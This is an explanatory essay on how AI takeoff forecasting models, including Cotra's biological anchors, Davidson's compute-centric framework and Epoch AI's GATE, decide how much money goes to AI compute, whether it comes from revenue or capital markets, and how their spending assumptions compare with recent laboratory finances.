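# How takeoff models finance AI compute, from revenue or from capital markets

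## Who pays for AI compute, and why a takeoff model needs a spending rule

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres and electricity those chips need. It is usually the largest cost for the companies that build the most advanced models, and the money comes from customers, shareholders, lenders, or the older businesses of a rich parent company. A takeoff model is a set of equations for how quickly AI would go from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. These models generally make capability depend on compute, which costs money, so they need a rule for how much money is available for compute each year. These rules differ considerably, and each is partly an assumption about who pays.

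In outline, a takeoff model repeats the same calculation for each period. It converts a quantity of compute into a level of capability, and that level into the share of tasks that AI can do. Some of those tasks are research tasks, so algorithms and chips improve faster, and the next period starts with better ones. The result is a set of dates and the intervals between them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes its example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose takeoff period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a laboratory keeps its usual allocation of compute and no regulation slows it down. The estimate also depends on an assumption about funding, because a laboratory that ran out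 of money halfway would follow a different path.

### From dollars to effective compute

Capability in these models follows effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI, has a compact way of tying this to money. Let H be the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware performs, and S the number of "effective" operations that each physical operation is worth. One effective operation a year then costs 1/(H × S) dollars, and a purchase of I dollars adds

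I × H × S

to the stock. For a sense of scale, Nvidia's H100 chip, at about $30,000, performs roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year, which makes H about 10¹⁸. That holds for small orders. A large cluster also needs cooling, networking and power equipment, and chip factories cannot expand quickly, so the millionth chip costs more than the first.

Better algorithms make every installed chip more useful, but better chips help only once someone buys them. Installed hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, at around 30% a year in *GATE*, so physical compute would shrink if spending stopped.

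Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so the contribution of each can be calculated separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates of about 1.3x a year for hardware price-performance and about 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5x a year (they also warn that the evidence on algorithms is consistent with anything from 2x to 6x). If training runs did not also get longer, spending must have grown about 3.8x a year, which is 5 divided by 1.3. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or 3.9 doublings, and spending accounts for 1.9 of them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) did a similar calculation with older figures,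 a 4x rise in compute and chips that double in efficiency every two years, and found that spending almost triples each year.

The spending rule affects the dates a takeoff model predicts. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a ten-thousandfold rise takes about 3.4 years. If spending stays flat and the other two growth rates don't change, the same rise takes about 6.8 years. Even 6.8 years is probably too short, because better algorithms come partly from experiments, which require buying compute.

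### The budget identity

For one laboratory over one year, the money for research compute obeys an accounting identity:

research compute spending = mR − other cash costs + F

R is that year's revenue. The gross margin, m, is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is mostly compute for running finished models (serving compute, or inference). Other cash costs are salaries, marketing, fees to partners, rent, interest and tax. F is external finance, which is money from selling shares, borrowing, or a parent company's other businesses, plus any cash the laboratory draws from its reserves and minus any it adds to them. Research compute, on the left, covers training runs, experiments and the staff's own use of the models.

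The reinvestment share, s, is the share of revenue that the business can put into research compute by itself. It equals (mR − other cash costs)/R, so the identity shortens to sR + F.

An invented laboratory has $100 million of revenue. Serving its customers costs $40 million, so m is 0.6 and mR is $60 million. Salaries and other expenses take $35 million, which leaves $25 million for research compute, so s is 0.25. In the same year the firm sells $200 million of new shares, banks $125 million and spends $75 million on research compute. F is therefore $75 million, not the full $200 million raised, and total research compute is $25 million plus $75 million, or $100 million.

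How a model treats reserves makes a large difference for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. The blogger thezvi reports from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company had raised $141.1 billion since it began and held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It had therefore spent only about $9.4 billion of the money raised. A modeller who counted each funding round as compute spending in the year of the round would overstate spending from these funds by more than a factor of ten.

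mR can also be negative. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024. If so, outside money paid for nearly half the cost of serving customers and all of the company's other costs. For 2025, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which did not cover the $7.33 billion cost of compute and infrastructure, let alone total operating expenses of $12.65 billion. The gap of about $8 billion between revenue and total operating expenses is only a rough guide to F, since operating expenses commonly include items that use no cash, such as shares given to staff.

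### Three ways to close the identity

The identity holds whether a firm is thriving or failing, and it yields no predictions until the modeller uses a spending rule to fix part of it.

Under a trend rule, the modeller fixes research compute spending, the left-hand side of the equation, in advance. Spending grows by some factor each year, perhaps up to a ceiling, and F is whatever amount balances the equation. The model includes no check on whether anyone would supply that amount. The forecasting models of Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson use assumed spending trends of this sort.

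Revenue-financed spending sets F to zero, so research compute is sR and, if s is constant, grows at the same rate as revenue. Taken strictly, this also rules out drawing on reserves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related rule, in which more capable AI raises output and output finances more compute. It makes the simplifying assumption that a 1% rise in output brings a 1% rise in the rate at which compute accumulates. Output in this model can mean either world GDP or the revenue of one AI firm. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar loop from output back to research. The choice between GDP and revenue matters because GDP includes the income that households and pension funds save and lend to laboratories, so an economy that pays for all its compute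 out of output may still contain laboratories with a very large F.

The last option is to let F depend on expected future value. Investors then fund compute until they expect the last dollar spent on it to only just earn back its cost. In *GATE*, a planner for the whole world makes this kind of calculation. Finance of this kind has a price and usually a limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which also separates reinvested profit from external finance, includes a cost of capital and a cap on how much the firm can borrow.

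Suppose the hypothetical laboratory doubles its revenue to $200 million in its second year, keeps the same margin, and has $60 million of other cash costs. It then has $60 million from sales left to spend on research compute.

| Rule | What the modeller fixes | Research compute | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Spending triples from $100m | $300m | $240m, whatever its source |
| Revenue-financed | F = 0 | $60m | 0 |
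| Expected future value | Investors judge that compute pays for itself up to $400m | $400m | $340m |

Sales are the same in every row, but the largest budget is more than six times the smallest. With F at zero, the laboratory has to cut its research compute from $100 million to $60 million in a year when its revenue doubled, because the earlier budget relied on outside money. In the bottom row, the budget would fall if investors lowered their estimate from $400 million to $150 million, even if the laboratory lost no customers.

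Real investors consider revenue when forming their expectations, so the rules are less separate in practice than in the table. Bengio and colleagues think companies may cut back sharply if their large investments don't bring in revenue, which would substantially slow the 5x yearly growth in training compute.

### Whose spending, and on what

So far "spending" has meant what a laboratory spends. The figures in the news are more often capital expenditure, or capex, which is what cloud companies pay for long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026), an investor's map of the industry, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle at about $431 billion in 2025 and their planned capex for 2026 at about $775 billion. A laboratory's spending is a different quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of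 its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

When a laboratory pays a cloud company a dollar for time on its chips, and the cloud company spends that dollar on more chips, the dollar appears in the laboratory's compute bill, the cloud company's capex and the chip maker's revenue. Adding the three together counts it three times. The timing also differs because, as Newton points out, the cloud company spreads the cost of its equipment over five years or more in its accounts, while the supplier books the revenue at once.

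Newton's remedy is to separate money that enters the AI industry from outside (customers' payments, investors' capital, the profits of a cloud company's older businesses) from money that AI companies pass among themselves. Only outside money bears on who pays. The distinction is harder to apply when a supplier is also a shareholder. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys shares in a laboratory, the laboratory spends the proceeds on that company's cloud, and the cloud company books the money as revenue. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The budget identity still holds in such cases, with the money counted as F on the right and research compute on the left, and the laboratory does get the chips. But the cloud company's revenue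 from the laboratory isn't evidence that final customers want that much AI.

A financing rule can also hold for a laboratory but not for the company that supplies its compute. A laboratory with F at zero may rent compute from a cloud company that borrowed to build the data centre. Revenue then pays the rent, while the capital market bears the risk that the rent will stop. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out what has to happen for the investment to pay off: capex has to turn into usable compute, the compute into paid demand, and the demand into cash left over after costs. A capex figure measures only the spending at the start of that chain.

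Models also differ in which spending they set. Cotra's model tracks spending on the largest single training run. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. A model of one firm sets that firm's yearly budget, which is several billion dollars for a leading laboratory. *GATE* sets world investment in compute, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and treats the size of the largest training run as a separate variable.

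To estimate a laboratory's total compute spending from the cost of a training run, a modeller needs to know what share of spending goes to such runs, and that share changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. At that ratio, a laboratory that spends $500 million on a final run spends about $5 billion on research and development compute. Research is in turn only part of total compute spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. The cost of training runs can therefore grow at a different rate from total spending. For example, a laboratory could double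 spending on its largest run by cutting experiments, without increasing its total spending.

### Run rate and booked revenue

R needs the same care, because laboratories and the press often quote a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what the firm earned over the year. The two are nearly the same for a firm that hardly grows. The broker InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, and its booked revenue for 2025 was about half that. The gap persisted in 2026. thezvi gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, a pace of $67 billion a year, and $35 billion for the twelve months to the end of September.

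Growth alone produces a gap of about this size. If revenue grows exponentially by a factor g over a year, the revenue booked that year is (1 − 1/g)/ln g of the annualized run rate at the end of the year. That is 72% when revenue doubles, 61% when it triples and 39% when it grows tenfold.

The budget identity for a past year should use booked revenue, because that is the money the firm had. The run rate is a better guide to what the firm could afford over the following year, provided that sales hold up. Using one in place of the other can reverse a conclusion. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was about 81 cents per dollar of its $9 billion run rate, which makes it seem that the company could nearly cover its costs from revenue. But the bill exceeded the revenue Anthropic booked that year, at about $1.60 per dollar.

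## Spending that follows an assumed trend in Cotra's and Davidson's models

The best-known example of a trend rule, in which the modeller fixes spending in advance, is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based the estimate partly on biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain. To work out when somebody could afford that much computation, she forecast chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and "willingness to spend", which is the cost of the computation in the most expensive training run to date.

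### Cotra's schedule

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasoning about spending. Her schedule starts at $1 billion for the largest run in 2025. That was a bold number in 2020, when Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased models had cost between $2 million and $8 million. To reach it, spending had to double about every six months. Cotra thought this fitted both the recent pace and the resources of companies such as Google, though she also had a more conservative forecast of $300 million.

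Cotra didn't think AI products had to earn much by then. She argued that excitement about deep learning was strong enough that several companies could pay for training runs costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the runs produced little more than good research results or a small commercial benefit.

For the years after 2025 Cotra changed her method. She estimated what a company might pay in 2040 for a run that could produce a transformative model, and then drew a line back to 2025. The prospect of such a model would be an enormous incentive, so she mostly looked at what companies could afford:

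- At the end of 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each.
- Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single risky project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
- If AI kept improving, these companies would become a larger part of the economy and could borrow and raise more.

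From this she concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040. The money would have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments as well as the final training run. Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation in the final run, and settled on $100 billion for that run.

A rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", while Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the model's value from 2025 onwards. The difference is small at first but matters by 2040:

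| Doubling time | Largest run in 2026 | In 2030 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.4bn | $5.7bn | $181bn |
| 2.26 years (exactly $1bn to $100bn) | $1.4bn | $4.6bn | $100bn |
| 2.5 years | $1.3bn | $4.0bn | $64bn |

In the middle row, the budget for the run in 2030 is $4.6 billion. In a 2022 update, Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar in 2030 buys four times as many, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. The run therefore gets about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 19 times as many as in 2025, with a factor of 4.6 from higher spending and a factor of 4 from cheaper computation. The whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the run, or between $9 billion and $46 billion, and the schedule does not determine where that money comes from.

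Growth can't continue at this rate forever, so Cotra capped the cost of the largest run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She compared the cap with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years (an average of 0.34% a year), and the Apollo Project, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years (0.9% a year). Training runs usually last months, so this generous cap allows faster spending than either project averaged. The comparison supports the cap only loosely, because governments paid for both projects and didn't expect to sell anything.

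Spending would also take a long time to reach the cap. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP at $233 billion in 2021. If that amount grows by 3% a year, spending in the middle row of the table reaches it around 2045. But Cotra has the doubling time lengthen before spending reaches the cap, which would make the date later.

Cotra's schedule departs from the past trend by assuming that spending growth slows sharply in 2025, and most of the schedule depends on that assumption. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training runs grew about 3.1x a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) from 2009 to 2022. If spending grew at that rate from a $1 billion run in 2025, it would reach the cap by about 2030.

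In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 but became slightly more pessimistic about spending. A market downturn had hit technology companies hard, and a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely to her than before. Her model had no variable for share prices or profits, so she had to adjust for the downturn herself.

### Davidson's framework

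Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, extends Cotra's approach. (Open Philanthropy is the grant-making foundation where Cotra had written her report.) Davidson adds an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks, including research tasks, and calculates how long it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this requires a ten-thousandfold increase in the effective compute of the largest training run. That increase can come from better algorithms (which Davidson calls "software"), more operations per dollar, or more dollars spent on the run. He splits the dollars into two parts:

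dollars spent on the run = world spending on AI computation × the run's share of that computation

Davidson's separation of total spending on chips from the share used for a training run is probably his main improvement on Cotra's treatment of spending. A company can raise the run's share quickly by using existing chips differently, but the world can raise total spending on chips only as fast as factories expand.

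Davidson expects investment to accelerate once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. His rates after that point are as follows:

| Quantity | Growth after "wake up" | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles about every 3 years | Largest run costs about 1% of world GDP |
| Largest run's share of world AI computation | About 3x a year | About 10%, within a few years |
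| Hardware research spending | 17% a year | 1% of world GDP |
| Software research spending | 25% a year | AI doing this research uses about 20% of world compute |

Before "wake up", the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year and the labour in software research by about 20%, so growth accelerates much more in hardware than in software. Davidson drew the figure for world spending from semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. For hardware research he looked at past growth in the field and at American defence and space research after the Second World War. These are precedents for how fast an industry can grow when demand suddenly jumps, whoever pays for it.

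"Wake up" occurs, and growth rates change, when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. This is a capability threshold, so it can be met before firms have made those adjustments or AI companies have received any money.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that at "wake up" the world spends $200 billion a year on AI computation and the largest run uses 0.5% of it, or $1 billion. A year later world spending is $252 billion and the share is 1.5%, so the run costs $3.8 billion. The year after that it costs $14 billion. In the third year the share reaches its limit of 10% and the run costs $40 billion. From then on the run can grow only as fast as world spending, about a quarter a year, so the fourth year's run costs $50 billion. At that rate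 the cost would reach $1 trillion 14 years after the third year. That is 1% of world GDP on Davidson's round figure of $100 trillion. He notes that his simulations usually reach full automation of cognitive tasks before training runs get that large.

The growth rate of the share is less certain than the example suggests. Davidson gives it as both about 3x a year and 72%. With the continuous compounding he uses elsewhere, 72% is only about 2.1x a year. Total spending on the largest run grows 3.8x a year using the first figure and 2.6x using the second. His total growth rate for effective compute just after "wake up" is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is closer to what the lower figure implies.

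Money for training raises effective compute as soon as someone uses the chips, but money for hardware research takes much longer. In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of *cumulative* research spending brings about five doublings of operations per dollar. The cumulative total includes decades of earlier spending, so it responds slowly when yearly spending speeds up. It was growing at about 5% a year, and Davidson calculates that its growth rate takes about eight years to exceed 10%. Operations per dollar therefore double about every three years at first. If cumulative spending grew at the full 17%, they would double every 0.8 years.

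Software responds less strongly to spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending brings only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so if cumulative spending grows 25% a year, efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years.

As AI improves, it also does some of the research, which multiplies the effect of the human effort that money pays for. If higher investment doubles the human input to hardware research and automation doubles what each unit of that input achieves, total input rises fourfold.

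### Where revenue enters the reasoning

Cotra and Davidson both considered future earnings when they chose their numbers for AI spending, but earnings don't affect those numbers afterward. Cotra expected successful AI companies to become a larger part of the economy, which would make it easier for them to borrow and attract investors. Davidson expected investment to rise quickly because AI investment at the time was only in the tens of billions of dollars, while he thought AI could add tens of trillions a year to world GDP before it could do every cognitive task.

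Cotra's rule comes down to the smaller of two quantities. If d is the doubling time in years, spending on the largest run in year t is

the lesser of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/d) and 1% of GDP

The assumed spending trend doesn't depend on laboratory revenue, gross margins or external finance. If a laboratory's revenue fell by half in 2031, the modelled budget for 2032 would be unaffected.

In a footnote to his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson writes that the growth in investment might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside investors. He doesn't "model either in detail" and estimates only the overall rate. In his model, a laboratory that funds itself entirely from sales therefore has the same spending path as one that sells nothing, provided their AI systems can do the same tasks.

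Davidson's equations do include one kind of income, because the budget for the largest training run is a share of world GDP, which AI raises as it takes over tasks. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending rises by the same four percentage points. This resembles the loop from output to compute in later growth models, but a laboratory's revenue in the early years has almost no effect on it. If AI companies' sales rose by $50 billion and all of it counted as new output, world GDP would be only 0.05% higher, even though those sales could determine whether a laboratory covers its compute bill or needs another funding round.

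### What companies have spent since

Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million in early 2026, which is the closest match to Cotra's unit. Cotra's schedule has $1 billion for 2025 and $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion for 2026. Her forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two or three, which is close given that it started from a few million dollars.

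Other forecasters did worse despite having more information. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. According to Hadshar, their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts implied a doubling time of 8.4 years after that. Epoch AI's estimates had already passed the 2024 forecast by 2023. Extending the superforecasters' trend to 2026 gives about $41 million, which is too low by a factor of 12. Many of them had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years, or that big companies were cutting budgets.

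OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on Cotra's figures for a single training run. Epoch AI reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, including serving customers, three times as much as in 2025. If final training runs still took 10% of research and development compute, as in the 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI's final runs together would cost at most $1.7 billion in 2025 and $5 billion in 2026, even if all its compute went to research and development. Cotra's figures are below both limits.

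The 10% figure fits less well with another of Cotra's assumptions, that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. At 10%, research and development compute alone cost 10 times as much as the final runs, which reaches the top of her range before salaries are added. If the ratio is still 10 in 2040, a $100 billion run needs a $1 trillion project, more than the hundreds of billions she thought a company could spend.

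These comparisons depend on how an estimate counts the cost of a run. Epoch AI's tool for projecting the number of large models defines "investment in the largest training run" as the purchase price of the whole computing cluster. If a laboratory buys a $7 billion cluster that lasts four years and uses it for a 100-day run, the run takes up about 7% of the cluster's life and costs about $480 million. Comparing the $7 billion, rather than the $480 million, with Cotra's schedule would make her forecast look far too low.

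The evidence on growth is less favourable to Cotra. Her schedule has spending on the largest training run rising by only 32% to 41% a year after 2025, while OpenAI's total compute spending is tripling. A June 2026 item on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. If hardware price-performance improves by 1.3x a year, that is roughly 2.5x a year in dollars. Neither figure measures a single training run, and a company can build a large site without using all of it for one model. Still, the slowdown Cotra expected doesn't seem to have started. If the cost of the largest run tripled each year from $500 million in 2026, spending would be well above her schedule by 2028.

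Davidson's rates are harder to test, because it isn't clear whether "wake up" has happened. On his figures, human labour earns about half of a world GDP of $100 trillion, so 6% of tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2% of that. But the 6% threshold refers to the tasks firms *could* automate, which nobody measures directly. If AI is still below it, investors have acted earlier than they do in the model.

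If we have already passed the "wake up" threshold, Davidson's growth rate for spending on the largest training run looks about right, but his rate for world spending looks too low. He assumes that spending on the largest run grows 2.6x to 3.8x a year after "wake up". The growth in training compute that Bengio and colleagues report implies 3.8x, provided that training runs haven't become longer. Davidson assumes that world spending doubles every three years, or grows 26% a year. Newton's figures for the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle imply a rise of 80% from 2025 to 2026. Those figures include buildings and equipment for other purposes, but that can't explain the whole difference.

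Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, is more favorable. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. The retrospective concludes that Cotra and Davidson were both "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on hardware prices. Their large mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. This verdict seems fair for the period up to 2025, in which Cotra had spending double every six months, but it is less informative about the later years, which make up most of her schedule.

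### The case for a trend rule, and the case against

The best argument for a trend rule is that outsiders can check it and replace it. Cotra's spending forecast consists of a starting value, a doubling time, and a cap that grows with GDP. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers for spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the change than any other input. Crox did something similar with Davidson's model, and according to Astral Codex Ten, its date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moves to 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. It would be harder to learn this much from a model in which spending depended on prices, margins and investors' beliefs, because a wrong date could come from any of them.

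A trend rule can also predict total spending correctly when the modeller is wrong about who pays. Cotra pictured cash-rich technology companies that would borrow against their market value. A large part of the money has instead gone through younger laboratories that sell shares to investors. Anthropic, for example, didn't earn enough in 2025 to cover its compute bill. A modeller in 2020 who capped spending at AI laboratories' revenue would have started from a very small figure and probably missed the build-out altogether.

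Trend rules are still in use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from the "stylized facts" that total research and development compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grow at a constant rate. The paper links the two trends and estimates how long a slowdown in compute would delay future milestones. The delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher standards of reliability. A trend rule can therefore represent a shortage of money, but the modeller has to decide when the shortage begins and how severe it is. Epoch AI's projection tool also relies on the modeller's choices, with one scenario that continues recent investment trends and two that depart from them.

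The main objection to this approach is that a spending path fixed in advance can't respond to earnings. The laboratory in the model buys the same number of chips whether AI products sell far better than expected or lose their customers. Cotra made an adjustment by hand when she lowered her expectations after the market fell in 2022, whereas a financing rule would make it inside the model. A modeller can always adjust the trend after the news arrives, but the model is meant to make predictions beforehand.

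A related problem is that past trends come mostly from a time when money was no obstacle. One of the tournament's forecasters put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million. Microsoft alone had more than $100 billion in cash, over 20,000 times as much. Spending could grow tenfold several times before anyone had to ask whether the product would earn the money back. The trend from those years reflects how much companies wanted to spend and is weak evidence about a time when the bill is as large as their revenue. Cotra tried to deal with this by changing her method in 2025, but she replaced the old trend with another fixed path.

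A spending trend in dollars doesn't determine how many chips the money buys. In a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that heavy demand could push chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, depending on how quickly chip production can expand. He hadn't analysed how large this effect might be. If a laboratory triples its spending while the price of a chip rises by half, it gets only twice as many chips. The same shortage could occur under other spending rules, but a firm that weighs costs against expected returns would buy less as prices rose, whereas a firm following a trend spends the planned amount anyway.

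## Spending chosen for its expected future value in Epoch's GATE model

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to spend on AI compute in every future year, weighing that against everything else the money could buy. The decision depends on the price of compute and on what AI will be worth later, not on what AI companies have earned so far.

### The planner's problem

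Economists use a planner of this kind to work out the best an economy could do. The planner in *GATE* maximises

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1]/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth, 0.25% a year. The planner adds up people's satisfaction from consumption over all future years, giving later years less weight. The discount rate β is 5% by default, so satisfaction next year counts about 95% as much as satisfaction today. The parameter η controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, when a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to them as it was before.

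By a standard result in growth theory, the required return on an investment is β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. That is about 9% a year if consumption grows 3% a year, and about 40% if it grows 24%. The planner requires a higher return when growth is fast because people who will soon be much richer have little reason to save.

World output Y, which starts at $110 trillion a year, has five uses:

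consumption + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

GATE's planner divides economic output among consumption and four kinds of investment: compute hardware (I_Q), chip research (I_H), algorithm research (I_S), and ordinary capital such as factories (I_K). Output is the only limit on total spending, so the planner can pay for compute by cutting consumption or building fewer factories, without borrowing.

The stock of effective compute, E, changes each year by

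(growth rate of S) × E − 0.3E + I_q × H × S

The three terms are improvements in algorithms, the loss of old hardware, and the purchase of new chips. I_q is what the new chips would cost at small-order prices, which is less than their actual cost, I_Q. Algorithms improve by 70% a year at the start, so E would initially grow by about 40% a year even if no one bought new chips. The planner divides E between training AI and running it on tasks it can already do.

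Research on algorithms and chips has steeply diminishing returns. The growth rate of S is proportional to I_S raised to the power 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises that growth rate by only about 10%. The same exponent applies to chips.

The computer starts from a guess at the whole plan and adjusts every year's decisions together, over a horizon of about 160 years, until it finds no further improvement. The model does not tie the first year's spending to what companies spent the year before, so Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model's early investment can differ greatly from today's.

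### From compute to automated work

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the size of the largest training run. *GATE* first scales that size up to allow for the extra computation a finished model can spend on a hard problem. If C is the result, then between a lower threshold C₀ and an upper threshold C₁,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀)/log(C₁/C₀)

The share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting value f₀, about 10%, when C is below C₀, and is 100% when C is above C₁. The default for C₁ is 10³⁶·⁵ operations, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's report on biological anchors. The default for C₀ works out to about 10³⁰·⁵, so each tenfold increase in C between the two thresholds lets AI do roughly another 15% of all tasks.

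The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the adjustment raises to about 1.6 × 10²⁸. With these settings, the largest run must grow about 200-fold before AI can do any new task, so early spending on training earns nothing for a while.

The compute used to run AI determines how many "digital workers" there are. One digital worker on the easiest task needs 10¹⁵ effective operations a year, and one on the hardest needs 10²⁴. Using all of the world's starting stock of 10²⁸ on the hardest task would therefore support only 10,000 workers.

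Output is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where A is a constant, K is ordinary capital and W combines the work done on all tasks by people and AI. Tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another, and the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes late. Suppose AI supplied unlimited work on every task it could do, no displaced worker changed jobs and capital stayed fixed. With the default settings, output would double once AI could do half of all tasks and would rise tenfold at 90%. If displaced workers could move freely to the remaining tasks, output would rise to about 3 and 45 times its original level.

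### The cost of building quickly

Chip factories take roughly two years to build, so *GATE* charges the planner more for each chip when purchases are large relative to the existing stock. Let V be the value of that stock at small-order prices and x the year's purchases as a fraction of it. The bill for the year is

I_Q = V/(χa) × [(1 + ax)^χ − 1]

The default exponent χ is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, and a is 2 years. The formula gives these costs:

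| Chips bought in a year, relative to existing stock | Bill, relative to value of existing stock | Cost per dollar's worth of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | $1.34 |
| 50% | 1.9 | $3.75 |
| 100% | 10 | $10 |
| 200% | 78 | $39 |
| 400% | 820 | $205 |

These costs limit the number of chips bought much more than the amount spent. At the default price of one dollar for 10¹⁸ operations a year, the starting stock is worth only about $10 billion, a cautious figure because Epoch AI cut existing estimates by about a factor of ten. Buying four times that stock in one year would cost $8.2 trillion, while the same chips would cost $40 billion at the small-order price. If the formula is applied as printed, most of a first-year compute budget in the trillions goes to the extra cost of buying quickly.

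### Why the best plan spends before AI earns much

The planner may still be willing to pay such prices, because buying compute today makes a very large future gain arrive sooner. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, give the basic reasoning in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They put total labour income worldwide at around $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture if it could do every task.

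Suppose full automation adds $50 trillion a year, and extra compute now makes it arrive in year 9 instead of year 10. The world gains an extra $50 trillion in year 9, which is worth $32 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. At the 40% return that the planner would require in a fast-growing economy, it is still worth $2.4 trillion, several times what the world was spending on AI in 2025.

Waiting also has benefits. With the default settings, a dollar buys about 27% more computation after a year of chip research, and better algorithms make later purchases more useful. But the adjustment costs favour starting early, because a larger stock this year makes next year's additions cheaper. In *GATE*'s published results, the value of earlier automation outweighs the benefits of waiting, so investment comes well before most of the income.

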